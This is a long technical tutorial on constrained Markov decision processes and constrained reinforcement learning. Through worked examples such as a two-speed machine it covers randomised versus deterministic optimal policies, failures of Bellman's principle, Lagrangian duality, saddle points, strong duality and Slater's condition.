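The coin toss between always slow and always fast has the same reward and cost as the stationary policy, so it is optimal too. The toss chooses fast with probability 1/2, while the stationary policy uses 4/9, because fast machines are sometimes Down. If half of a large group of machines always run slow and half always run fast, then half of the working machines run fast at step 0. At step 1, half of the fast machines are Down, so only a third of the working machines run fast. At step 2 the fraction is 3/7. The average over all steps, weighted by discounting and by the number of working machines, is 4/9. A machine that ran fast with probability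 1/2 whenever it was working would have an expected cost of 0.89 and exceed the budget.

Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, give a formula for converting a stationary policy that randomises in state s into an equivalent toss at the start. The toss selects action a with probability x(s,a) divided by the share of time that the policy would spend in s if it always took a there. An always-fast machine works 80% of the time and an always-slow machine works all the time, so the probabilities are 0.4/0.8 = 1/2 for fast and 0.5/1 = 1/2 for slow.

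The equation x_S + 1.25x_F = 1 holds for every policy that starts in Working, including those with memory. All of them therefore satisfy J_r = 2 + 0.75 J_c, so any policy with an expected cost of exactly 0.8 is optimal. One such policy runs slow at step 0 and fast at every later working step, without randomising. The slow step has zero cost and leaves the machine in Working. Always running fast from there has an expected cost of 1.6, which discounting by one step halves to 0.8. This policy is not stationary, because its action in Working depends on whether the first step is over.

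These three policies have the same occupancy measure, but their runs differ greatly:

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Runs over budget | Standard deviation of a run's cost | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss once, then always slow or always fast | 2.6 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.81 | 2 |
| Fast with probability 4/9 at each working step | 2.6 | 0.8 | 48% | 0.51 | 2 |
| Slow once, then always fast | 2.6 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.11 | 1 |

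They are equivalent in both the CMDP and its linear program, but an operator who cares about the worst runs should prefer the third policy. Denardo and colleagues point out that a mixture of deterministic policies can always match the occupancy measure of a randomised stationary policy, but not always the probabilities of whole runs. In this machine, most runs of the 4/9 policy contain both speeds, but no run of the coin-toss policy does.

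### One more constraint, one more randomisation

The achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Denardo and colleagues note that its corners are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. If a policy randomises between two actions in a state it visits, its occupancy measure lies on the line segment between the two measures obtained by fixing each action in that state. It therefore cannot be a corner, because a corner never lies strictly between two other points of the polytope. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this argument for long-run averages, assuming that every stationary policy leads to a single recurring set of states. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove that the corners still come from deterministic policies in much more general state spaces and without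 discounting, provided the occupancy measure is finite.

A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some corner, which is why an ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. A budget cuts the polytope with a plane and removes the part where the cost is too high. This creates new corners where the plane crosses an edge, and an edge consists of the mixtures of two deterministic policies. For the two-speed machine, the polytope is a line segment from always slow to always fast, and the budget cuts it in the middle. If the best point is a new corner, maximising the Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier cannot distinguish it from the rest of the edge.

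A second budget can cut the first cut, and the new corner may then lie inside a two-dimensional face, where it takes three deterministic policies to make the mixture. Consider a driver who chooses among three routes every day and always returns to the same state:

- The motorway earns 3 and uses fuel.
- The road through town earns 2 and makes noise.
- The detour earns 1 and does neither.

Without a budget, the driver always takes the motorway. If a fuel budget limits the motorway to 30% of discounted time, the best policy is to spend 30% on the motorway and the other 70% on the town road. If a noise budget also limits the town road to 30%, the driver has to spend the remaining 40% on the third route, so each budget adds one action to the policy.

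In general, with m budgets, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most m states and uses at most m more actions than a deterministic policy does. The linear program has |S| flow equations and m budget constraints, so if it has a solution, it has one at a corner, where at most |S| + m unknowns are positive. If the policy visits every state, each state needs at least one positive unknown, which leaves at most m for extra actions. In states that it never visits, the policy can take any fixed action. A budget that the policy does not fully use adds no extra action. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves the same bound for countably infinite state spaces.

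With m budgets, some optimal policy is a mixture of at most m + 1 deterministic policies. Denardo and colleagues add that one can order these policies so that each differs from the next in only one state. A problem with a million states and one budget thus has an optimal policy that tosses a coin once to choose between two deterministic policies that differ in only one state.

A stationary policy may still have to randomise every time it returns to the same state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that some optimal policy avoids this by becoming stationary and deterministic after a finite number of steps. Before then, randomisation adds at most m actions in total. For the two-speed machine with a budget of 1 instead of 0.8, one such policy runs fast with probability 1/4 at step 0 and then always runs fast. Its expected cost is ¼ × 1.6 + ¾ × 0.8 = 1. With the original budget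 of 0.8, the probability of running fast at step 0 is zero, so the policy runs slow once and then always fast.

### The best policy depends on the start

The starting distribution μ appears in the flow equations, so the solution can change with it. If the two-speed machine starts in Down, always running fast uses exactly the budget of 0.8 and earns 1.6. The 4/9 policy is also feasible from Down, but it has a cost of only 0.4 and earns 1.3. If the machine is equally likely to start in either state, the best stationary policy runs fast with probability 8/13. No stationary policy is optimal for all three starting distributions.

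This conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, which in an ordinary MDP guarantees that an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it reaches. Suppose the machine starts in Working, follows the 4/9 policy and breaks down. An operator who solved the problem afresh from Down, with a budget of 0.8, would switch to always fast. But planning from the outset to switch at the first breakdown gives an expected cost from Working of 0.87, which is over the budget.

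Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) drew attention to this problem with an example that Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyse in detail. A system must not spend more than 12.5% of its long-run time in bad states, on average over runs. With probability 1/2 it enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever anyone does. Otherwise it arrives at a state y with two options:

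- Option a leads to a region that earns 10 per step.
- Option b leads to a region that earns 20 per step and has 10% of its time in bad states.

At y, b satisfies the limit and earns more than a. But measured from the start, choosing b gives an average of ½(20% + 10%) = 15%, which is too high, so the policy has to choose a. The risk in the first region therefore rules out b at y, even though the system can no longer enter that region.

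Chong and colleagues show that a form of the principle still holds, because the policy is optimal at y if the limit there is changed. The first region uses 10 of the 12.5 percentage points, since half of the runs spend 20% of their time in bad states. The remaining 2.5 points belong to the half of runs that reach y, so the limit from y onwards is 5%. They prove this for long-run averages. The two-speed machine shows the same pattern with discounting, since the 4/9 policy is optimal from Down if the budget there is 0.4. This residual budget is the amount the original plan assigned to Down. It does not depend on what a particular run has already spent, which is at least 1 by the first breakdown.

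Residual limits can also be far too generous. In another example by Chong and colleagues, a person wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30% and has a small chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is below 1/11, the optimal policy is to squander the money after a win, because a win is so unlikely that going broke afterwards hardly changes the average.

Haviv proposed requiring the limit to hold in every run, with probability 1. That prevents the squandering, but in Haviv's own example it leaves no feasible policy, since half of the runs enter the first region and exceed 12.5% there. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the decisions can affect. In the example, this means setting separate limits for the two regions that follow y and none for the first region, which makes b the right choice. This seems sensible when the regions are clearly separate. But it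 changes the problem, because the overall average can now exceed 12.5%, which a regulator who cares about that average may not accept.

The difficulty also arises in realistic tasks. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) considers an agent that must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states with a required probability. Such a task always has separate final regions, the target and the unsafe set, which is the structure where Haviv's problem arises. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) recovers a recursive equation by allowing only deterministic stationary policies and imposing a uniform condition on feasibility. If the two-speed machine had to meet the budget of 0.8 from both states, always running fast would fail from Working, and always running slow would be the only deterministic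 policy left.

### The price of forbidding randomisation

If the operator of the two-speed machine insists on a deterministic policy, the only feasible one is always slow, which earns 2, compared with 2.6 for the best stationary policy. The loss is much larger with a budget of 1.59. The best stationary policy then earns about 3.19, but always fast is still infeasible and the best deterministic policy still earns 2. Every policy for this machine earns between 2 and 3.2, so an operator who rules out randomisation gives up almost the whole difference between the best and the worst. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* reaches the same conclusion from a different two-state example.

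In this example, a policy that may depend on time can also earn 2.6 without randomising, by running slow once and then always fast. The loss of 0.6 therefore comes from forbidding both randomisation and dependence on time.

Deterministic policies are also hard to find. The reason is a link with the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether one can follow the arrows of a network, visit every point exactly once and return to the start. This problem is NP-complete: an efficient general method for it would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody knows one. Feinberg's *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* shows that it is a special case of finding the best deterministic policy in a discounted CMDP. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a short version of the reduction:

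1. Take a network with N points. Make each point a state and each outgoing arrow an action that leads with certainty to the next point. A deterministic policy then chooses one arrow at every point.
2. Choose a starting point s₀, and let every step out of s₀ cost 1 and all other steps cost 0.
3. From s₀, a deterministic policy follows a fixed route. If the route never returns to s₀, the discounted cost is 1. If it returns after k steps, it repeats forever, and the cost is 1 + γ^k + γ^(2k) + … = 1/(1 − γ^k).
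4. Before it returns, the route cannot visit any other point twice, because it would then go round in a loop that misses s₀. So k is at most N, and k = N means that the route is a Hamiltonian cycle.
5. Require the cost to be exactly 1/(1 − γ^N), with one constraint from above and one from below. A deterministic policy can satisfy both if and only if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

With four points and γ = 1/2, a Hamiltonian cycle has a cost of 16/15, a loop of three points has a cost of 8/7, a loop of two has a cost of 4/3, and a route that never returns has a cost of 1. The upper limit rules out the short loops, and the lower limit rules out the routes that never return. Any method that quickly determines whether a feasible deterministic policy exists could therefore also quickly determine whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

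Finding the best deterministic policy, rather than just a feasible one, is hard even with a single budget. Suppose the reward equals the cost and only the upper limit is kept. The feasible deterministic policies are then the Hamiltonian cycles and the routes that never return to the start, and the best reward is 1/(1 − γ^N) only if a Hamiltonian cycle exists.

Randomisation removes the difficulty because it allows costs between those of deterministic policies. Suppose the four-point network has no Hamiltonian cycle but has a loop of three points through s₀ and a route from s₀ that never returns. A policy that chooses the loop with probability 7/15 and the other route with probability 8/15 has an expected cost of 16/15. The linear program easily finds such a policy, but the policy doesn't show whether a Hamiltonian cycle exists. *A non-standard branch and bound method for the Hamiltonian cycle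 problem* uses a related linear system, whose solutions identify a Hamiltonian cycle only when each state uses a single action.

Despite the drawbacks, there are reasons to want a deterministic policy. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs* (2021) mentions that such policies need little computation to run. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a website that randomly chooses which page each customer sees. This makes it hard to explain to a customer why they got a particular page, or to hold anyone accountable for the choice. Self-driving cars raise the same problem. Storing the random number generator's seed makes a decision reproducible but doesn't provide a reason for it.

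How much these objections matter depends on the application. If the only concern is wear on a machine, nobody is owed an explanation for a particular fast step, and it makes little sense to give up 0.6 of reward to avoid a coin toss. When the decisions affect people, moving the toss to the start of the run does not answer the objection, because two people in the same situation may still be treated differently purely by chance. A deterministic rule that depends on time, such as "slow on the first step, fast afterwards", can sometimes replace the coin toss, and one can at least write it down and check it.

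## How does the Lagrangian turn the constrained problem into a saddle-point problem?

The Lagrangian method replaces the strict budget with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. It is also called Lagrangian relaxation because the penalty is looser than a strict limit. For any fixed λ, the problem is an ordinary MDP. The method then searches for the right λ, which is a single number if there is one budget.

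### A problem with one variable

Suppose we want to minimise x² subject to x ≥ 1. The answer is 1, at x = 1. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, uses this problem to introduce the multiplier. Drop the constraint, and charge λ ≥ 0 for each unit by which x falls short of 1:

L(x,λ) = x² + λ(1 − x)

For a fixed λ, L is smallest at x = λ/2, where it equals λ − λ²/4. A value of λ = 1 is too low because it gives x = 0.5, and λ = 3 is too high because it gives x = 1.5. Both give L = 0.75. At λ = 2, the minimum is at x = 1 and L = 1, which is the answer to the original problem. No other λ gives a value as high as 1, so every λ gives a lower bound on the answer, and the largest of these bounds equals the answer.

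The multiplier also measures how quickly the optimal value changes as the constraint's limit changes. If the limit on x rises from 1 to 1.01, the smallest possible x² rises from 1 to 1.0201, an increase of about 2 × 0.01, where 2 is the multiplier. Economists call this rate of change the shadow price of the constraint.

### The Lagrangian of a CMDP

A CMDP maximises reward, so the charge has a minus sign:

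L(π,λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

At λ = 2, the Lagrangian subtracts 1 from a policy's return if the policy exceeds the budget by 0.5 and adds 1 if it stays 0.5 below the budget. With several costs, each has its own multiplier and term.

Now fix a policy and choose the λ ≥ 0 that makes L as small as possible. There are two cases:

- If J_c(π) ≤ d, the bracket is zero or negative, so no price can push L below J_r(π). At λ = 0, L equals J_r(π), so this is the minimum.
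- If J_c(π) > d, L keeps falling as λ rises, and it has no lower limit. The minimum is minus infinity.

A feasible policy thus keeps its ordinary reward, and an infeasible one can never win. The constrained problem is therefore the same as

max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π,λ) ]

For the two-speed machine with d = 0.8, the always-slow policy has L = 2 + 0.8λ, whose minimum over λ ≥ 0 is 2. The always-fast policy has L = 3.2 − 0.8λ, which decreases without bound as λ grows. The policy that runs fast with probability 4/9 has a cost of exactly 0.8, so its L is 2.6 for every λ, and no policy has a higher minimum.

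This max-min form is no easier to solve than the original problem, since the inner minimum only enforces the same budget constraint. It becomes useful when we swap the maximum and the minimum.

### The dual problem

In the min-max form, the price comes first and the policy responds to it:

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ max over π of L(π,λ) ]

This is the dual problem, and the original is the primal problem. The inner maximum is the dual function D(λ). It is never below the constrained optimum, a fact known as weak duality. The proof takes one line. For any λ ≥ 0 and any feasible π,

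D(λ) ≥ L(π,λ) ≥ J_r(π)

The left inequality holds because D(λ) is the largest L of any policy. The right one holds because the constraint term in L never lowers the objective for a feasible policy. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give the same proof for minimisation problems, with the inequalities reversed, and stress that it does not require convexity. The two optimal values are guaranteed to be equal only under additional conditions, which are mild for CMDPs.

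Weak duality lets us check how close a policy is to optimal without knowing the optimum. If a feasible policy of the two-speed machine has a reward of 2.5 and D(λ) = 2.8 for some multiplier λ, the policy is within 0.3 of the optimum. This check requires the true maximum of the Lagrangian over policies. A learning algorithm that stops short of the maximizing policy underestimates D(λ), so its estimate may not be an upper bound.

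The dual function D(λ) is also convex. For a fixed policy π, L is a straight line in λ with intercept J_r(π) and slope d − J_c(π), and D(λ) is the height of the highest line at λ. At the midpoint of any two multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, each policy's L is the average of its values at λ₁ and λ₂, which are at most D(λ₁) and D(λ₂). So D at the midpoint is at most the average of D(λ₁) and D(λ₂). The same argument works for any other point between them, using a weighted average.

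Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. The search over policies has no such guarantee because it is not convex, as Paternain, Chamon and colleagues point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019). With continuous states, it also has infinitely many unknowns, whereas the dual problem has only one per constraint.

### A fixed price gives an ordinary MDP

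Evaluating D(λ) means finding the best policy at that price. Reward and cost are both expected discounted sums over the same runs, so we can combine them step by step:

L(π,λ) = E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t) − λ c(s_t,a_t) ) ] + λd

The last term is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which one is best. The rest is the expected discounted reward of an ordinary MDP with the same states, actions and transitions, but with the scalarised reward r − λc. The relaxation is useful because any standard solver applies to this MDP. Some deterministic policy is again optimal and can be found by solving the optimality equation. Lu and colleagues' algorithm treats the solver as a black box that takes a reward function and returns a policy.

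The values of the reward and the constraint can be learned together or separately. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, train one estimate of the future scalarised reward. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead keeps separate estimates for the reward and the constraint, and uses λ to combine them. For a given policy, changing λ makes the single estimate incorrect but leaves the separate estimates correct.

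In the two-speed machine, slow has a scalarised reward of 1 and fast has 2 − λ. Always fast has 1.6 expected discounted fast steps, so it earns 1.6(2 − λ) = 3.2 − 1.6λ. Always slow earns 2. One of these two is the best policy at any price, since they are the only deterministic ones. Adding λd = 0.8λ to each gives

D(λ) = the larger of 2 + 0.8λ and 3.2 − 0.8λ

| Price λ | Best deterministic policy | Its cost | D(λ) |
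|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always fast | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | always fast | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.75 | both tie | 1.6 or 0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | always slow | 0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | always slow | 0 | 3.6 |

The lowest value is 2.6, at λ = 0.75, and it equals the reward that the linear program found. The two speeds tie at this λ because the net gain from a fast step is also 0.75. A fast step earns 1 more than a slow one, but it has a probability of ½ of leading to Down. At λ = 0.75, Working has a value of 2 and Down has a value of 1, so this risk reduces the gain by ½ × ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.25 after discounting.

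The same reasoning explains a multiplier in a larger problem. Rawat simulates a factory with a carbon budget that can use dirty or clean energy. Dirty energy costs 2 per unit of output and emits 3 tons, while clean energy costs 5 and emits half a ton. Switching one unit of output to clean energy therefore costs 3 more and cuts emissions by 2.5 tons, or 1.20 per ton, which is the exact multiplier. At this carbon price, the two energy sources cost the same once emissions are priced in, and the optimal policy randomises between them in one state.

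### Which way should the price move?

To minimise D, we need its slope. Let π_λ be a best policy at price λ. At any other price λ′,

D(λ′) ≥ L(π_λ,λ′) = D(λ) + (λ′ − λ)(d − J_c(π_λ))

The line for π_λ therefore touches D at λ and never rises above it. If D has a slope at that point, it must be the slope of the line:

D′(λ) = d − J_c(π_λ)

This is a case of Danskin's theorem, which economists call the envelope theorem. The best policy may change with λ, but this has no first-order effect on D because π_λ is already the best policy at λ. Running π_λ and measuring its cost is therefore enough to find the slope of D.

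To descend D, we move λ in the direction of J_c(π_λ) − d. If the policy's cost exceeds d, λ increases, and the next policy is penalized more heavily for cost. If the policy's cost is below d, λ decreases, though never below zero. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) alternates these steps with policy improvements, as do most algorithms in this family.

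D has a kink, and therefore no slope, at any λ where policies with different costs tie for the best. As λ increases past that point, the slope jumps from d minus the highest of those costs to d minus the lowest. In the two-speed machine, it jumps from −0.8 to 0.8 at λ = 0.75. In the one-variable problem, D has no kink because the best choice, x = λ/2, is unique and changes smoothly with λ.

With finitely many states and actions, D consists of finitely many straight pieces. If the best multiplier is positive, the minimum lies at a kink unless D has a flat piece there, which requires a deterministic policy whose cost is exactly d. So D usually has no slope at the minimum, which is the point an algorithm is looking for. Lu and colleagues add a bonus for randomness to the reward, which makes the best policy unique and smooths out the kink, but also means they solve a slightly different problem.

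### Saddle points and complementary slackness

A saddle point is a policy π* and a multiplier λ* ≥ 0 such that, for every policy π and every λ ≥ 0,

L(π,λ*) ≤ L(π*,λ*) ≤ L(π*,λ)

No other policy raises the Lagrangian, and no other price lowers it. The name comes from the shape of a saddle, whose centre is the highest point in one direction and the lowest in another. The policy at a saddle point always solves the constrained problem. The argument, which the University of Washington's *Convex Optimization, Saddle Point Theory, and Lagrangian Duality* sets out for minimisation, has three steps:

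1. If π* exceeded the budget, a higher price would lower L(π*,λ), which contradicts the right inequality. So π* is feasible.
2. For a feasible policy, the lowest value of L over all prices is J_r(π*). So L(π*,λ*) = J_r(π*), which means that λ*(J_c(π*) − d) = 0.
3. For any other feasible policy π, J_r(π) ≤ L(π,λ*) ≤ L(π*,λ*) = J_r(π*). So π* is optimal.

The equation in step 2, called complementary slackness, means that the multiplier is zero or the policy uses the whole budget. If the two-speed machine's budget were 2, always fast would leave 0.4 unused, and the multiplier would be 0. Both conditions can hold when the budget is 1.6, because always fast uses all of it and every multiplier from 0 to 0.75 minimises D. Increasing the budget from there would not increase the reward, but decreasing it would lower the reward by 0.75 per unit.

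The three steps show that a saddle point gives an optimal policy, but not that a saddle point exists. *Primal-dual programs for the constrained optimal impulse control* (2025) studies a related discounted problem in which a controller chooses when to intervene in a system. It proves that, when some solution keeps every cost strictly below its limit, a solution and a multiplier are both optimal if and only if they form a saddle point.

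For the two-speed machine with d = 0.8, the 4/9 policy and λ = 0.75 form a saddle point. The policy has L = 2.6 at every λ, and at λ = 0.75 every policy has L = 2.6, because J_r = 2 + 0.75 J_c for all of them. Always fast therefore also maximises L at λ = 0.75, but it is not part of a saddle point, because its J_c is twice d, so raising λ would lower its L. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that when there is no duality gap, every optimal policy is among the policies that maximise L at λ*, but always fast shows that the converse is false.

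### A game between a policy player and a price player

We can also think of the Lagrangian as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the policy π to maximize L(π,λ) and the other chooses the multiplier λ to minimize it.

Going second is never a disadvantage, since that player already knows the other's choice. In the max-min form, the price player goes second and can raise the price without limit if the policy violates the constraint. In the min-max form, the policy player goes second and responds to a known price. The policy player therefore does at least as well in the min-max form, which is weak duality again, and the duality gap is what that player gains from going second. If the policy player of the two-speed machine could use only the two deterministic policies, they would earn 2 by going first and 2.6 by going second. With randomised policies, they would earn 2.6 in either order.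 At a saddle point, neither player would want to change their choice after seeing the other's.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) trains a warehouse controller by playing this game repeatedly. In each round, a "Learner" trains a policy for the current multipliers. A "Regulator" then measures how far the policy is from each limit and adjusts the multipliers.

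### How is a multiplier different from a hand-set weight?

A penalty weight w and a multiplier λ = w give the same reward, r − wc, and so the same best policies. The difference is in how we choose the value. Setting w by hand means guessing, as Ramirez and colleagues object. The dual problem instead takes the limit d as an input and looks for the multiplier that fits it.

If π_w is the best policy at a hand-set weight w, it is optimal for the constrained problem whose budget equals its own cost. Any policy with a higher reward and the same or lower cost would also have a higher penalised reward, so π_w would not be the best at w. But that budget may not be the intended one. In the two-speed machine, a weight of 0.74 gives a cost of 1.6 and a weight of 0.76 gives a cost of 0, so someone tuning the weight by hand would keep getting costs above or below the budget of 0.8.

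In an early experiment, Tessler and colleagues compared a fixed penalty weight with a learned multiplier on six simulated robots, with a limit of 25% on average motor torque. A fixed weight of 0.1 reduced torque to 15.7% on Hopper but left it at 32.8% on Swimmer. On HalfCheetah, the same weight cut torque to 13.9% and reward to about zero. With a learned multiplier, HalfCheetah earned a reward of 1,547 at 26.7% torque, slightly over the limit.

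The comparison is not entirely fair to fixed weights, because the researchers tried only four values, including zero. The learned multiplier also did not always do better. On Walker2d, the agent trained with no penalty stayed within the limit at 24.6% and earned a reward of 3,364. With a learned multiplier, it used 25.2% and earned only 592.

More recently, Rawat compared a learned multiplier with the exact one in the carbon factory problem, which is small enough to solve by linear programming. Nobody had to guess the multiplier's value. Over ten training runs, it rose from zero and settled at about 1.40, somewhat above the exact value of 1.20. The policy emitted 28.4 discounted tons on average, within the budget of 31.35, and earned 178.4, compared with the optimum of 186.4.

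Fixing the multiplier can still be reasonable when there is another way to control the outcome. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) fixes it for a simulated cleaning task whose reward differs by design from the true goal. It derives an identity, specific to that task, that turns a hard cap on the cost signal into a guaranteed bound on performance at the true goal.

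## When do the constrained problem and its dual have the same value?

By weak duality, the dual value is never below the best reward within the budget. When the two are equal, strong duality holds and the duality gap is zero. In the two-speed machine, both values are 2.6. The standard theorem guarantees equality for convex problems, which have a concave objective and convex constraint functions. A CMDP is not a convex problem when the unknowns are the policy's action probabilities.

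For example, suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms. Turning right there leads to the second room, where turning right earns 1. Turning left in either room ends the run. If the agent turns right with probability p in the first room and q in the second, its expected reward is pq, ignoring the discount. The policy halfway between always left and always right has reward ¼, which is less than the average of the two, so the reward is not concave in (p,q). The policy halfway between (1,0) and (0,1) also has reward ¼, although both of those have reward 0, so the reward is not convex either. If the 1 is a cost instead and the budget is 0, (1,0) and (0,1) are feasible but the policy halfway between them is not, so the set of feasible policies is not convex. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) notes that strong duality still holds, citing a theorem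 in Altman's 1999 book.

We can avoid this difficulty by tossing a coin before the run to choose which of two policies to follow. The expected rewards and costs are then exactly the averages of the two policies' values, and some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure as this mixture. Both of the following proofs rely on this.

### A proof by linear programming

In terms of occupancy measures, the constrained problem is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual with one unknown per constraint. Let v(s) be the unknown for the flow equation of state s, and λ the one for the budget. After rescaling the shares of time to discounted totals, the dual program is to

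minimise Σ μ(s) v(s) + λd

subject to λ ≥ 0 and, for every state s and action a,

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

For a fixed λ, applying the inequality repeatedly along the steps of any policy shows that v(s) is at least that policy's value at s under the scalarised reward r − λc. The optimal values of the scalarised MDP satisfy all the inequalities, so they are the smallest possible v. Minimising over v therefore gives D(λ), and minimising over λ as well gives the Lagrangian dual problem.

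For the two-speed machine, the inequalities reduce to v(Working) ≥ 2 for slow and v(Working) ≥ 3.2 − 1.6λ for fast. Minimising v(Working) + 0.8λ gives λ = 0.75, v(Working) = 2 and a total of 2.6.

If a linear program has a feasible solution and its objective is bounded, the program and its dual both attain their optimal values, and these are equal. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (2026) uses the same theorem for programs that approximate an ordinary MDP. In a finite CMDP, the objective is always bounded because discounted rewards are bounded, so feasibility is the only condition needed for the two values to be equal. Feasibility also ensures that a best multiplier exists.

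With infinitely many states, the program has infinitely many unknowns, so the theorem no longer applies automatically. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proved that the two programs have the same value for countably many states under appropriate conditions. His result covers total expected costs, including discounted costs as a special case.

### A proof from the reward–budget curve

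Paternain and colleagues took another route, which also works for continuous states and actions. Let F(d) be the best expected reward with budget d. The main steps, for one cost, are these:

1. Take two budgets d₁ and d₂ with optimal policies π₁ and π₂, and toss a coin that picks π₁ with probability w. The expected cost is at most wd₁ + (1 − w)d₂, and the expected reward is wF(d₁) + (1 − w)F(d₂). The best reward at the averaged budget is at least as high, so F is concave.
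2. If some budget below d is also feasible, there is a straight line that touches the graph of F at d and never goes below it. Let λ* be its slope, which is not negative because a larger budget never reduces the best reward.
3. Every policy π satisfies J_r(π) ≤ F(J_c(π)) ≤ F(d) + λ*(J_c(π) − d). Rearranging gives L(π,λ*) ≤ F(d) for every policy, so D(λ*) ≤ F(d). Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, so the two are equal.

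Paternain and colleagues average the occupancy measures instead of tossing a coin. They use Borkar's 1988 result that these measures form a convex set, and they replace steps 2 and 3 with a general theorem on concave functions.

The argument can also work when the reward and cost are nonlinear in the occupancy measure. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) states a version for concave functions of the occupancy measure, such as how evenly an agent spreads its time over the states. This version requires that some policy satisfy the constraints strictly and that the achievable occupancy measures, together with their limits, form a convex set.

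The proof also gives a picture of the dual problem. Each policy is a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis. For any λ ≥ 0, the line with slope λ and height D(λ) at cost d is the lowest line of that slope with no policy above it. The dual problem is to choose the slope that minimizes this line's height at d. There is a gap if even the minimum height is greater than every feasible policy's reward.

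### What does Slater's condition add?

Slater's condition is that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget. Step 2 needs this condition because at the smallest feasible budget the only line that touches the curve may be vertical. This happens in a problem with a single state where the action is any number a from 0 to 1, with reward a, cost a² and γ = ½. For budgets d up to 2, the best policy always takes a = √(d/2) and earns √(2d), so the curve is vertical at d = 0. With a budget of 0, the best reward is 0 and D(λ) = 1/(2λ) for λ ≥ ½. D(λ) approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it, so the constrained problem and its dual have the same value even though no multiplier attains it.

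This cannot happen in a finite CMDP, because F consists of finitely many straight pieces. But without Slater's condition, the set of optimal multipliers may have no upper bound. For example, if the two-speed machine has a budget of 0, the only feasible policy is to always run slow. D(λ) is then the larger of 2 and 3.2 − 1.6λ, so every λ of at least 0.75 is optimal.

With Slater's condition, there is an upper limit. Let π₀ be a policy whose cost is below d, and call d − J_c(π₀) its slack. By strong duality, the optimal reward J_r(π*) equals D(λ*), which is at least L(π₀,λ*). Therefore

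J_r(π*) ≥ J_r(π₀) + λ*(d − J_c(π₀))

and, after rearranging,

λ* ≤ (J_r(π*) − J_r(π₀)) / (d − J_c(π₀))

In the two-speed machine with d = 0.8, the policy of always running slow earns 2 and has a slack of 0.8. The bound is (2.6 − 2)/0.8 = 0.75, which equals the best multiplier because the curve is straight between the two policies. The bound is the slope of the chord from the safe policy to the optimum. On a curve that bends, this chord is steeper than the curve at the optimum, so the bound is larger than the best multiplier. In the example with actions from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.02, the best multiplier is 5 but the bound from a = 0 is 10.

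With several budgets, the same argument requires a single safe policy that meets all the limits strictly, and it bounds the sum of the multipliers by dividing by that policy's smallest slack. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) gives the simpler bound of 1 divided by the slack.

Strong duality is harder to guarantee when the safety thresholds must be learned from data, as Zuo and He (2025) show in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*. Their example is a self-driving car on an unfamiliar road. The agent estimates each threshold, then tightens or loosens it by a margin of error. Strong duality holds for the tightened problem only if some policy satisfies the tightened thresholds with slack. Early in training, when the margins are wide, there may be no such policy even if the true problem has plenty of slack.

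The optimal reward is not known in advance, so algorithms usually replace the numerator with an upper bound on it. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) assume rewards between 0 and 1 and search for λ between 0 and 1/((1 − γ)ξ), where ξ is the slack. With rewards up to 2, the corresponding limit for the two-speed machine is 2/(½ × 0.8) = 5. This is far above 0.75, but it still keeps the search interval finite.

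A bounded multiplier also helps convert an error in value into a bound on overspending. Suppose a policy's shortfall in reward, plus a penalty of C per unit of overspend, is at most δ. Each unit of overspend can raise the reward by at most λ*, so if C > λ*, the overspend is at most δ/(C − λ*). In the two-speed machine, C = 1.5 and δ = 0.03 give an overspend of at most 0.04. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) extends a bound of this kind from convex optimisation to CMDPs.

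Slater's condition does not ensure that an optimal solution exists. Rawat gives the example of minimising e^(−x) subject to x ≥ 0, where strong duality holds but no x attains the infimum of 0, so there is no saddle point. A feasible finite CMDP always has an optimal policy, because its linear program has an optimal solution.

### What is one more unit of budget worth?

The best multiplier is the slope of the reward–budget curve. For the two-speed machine, the curve is

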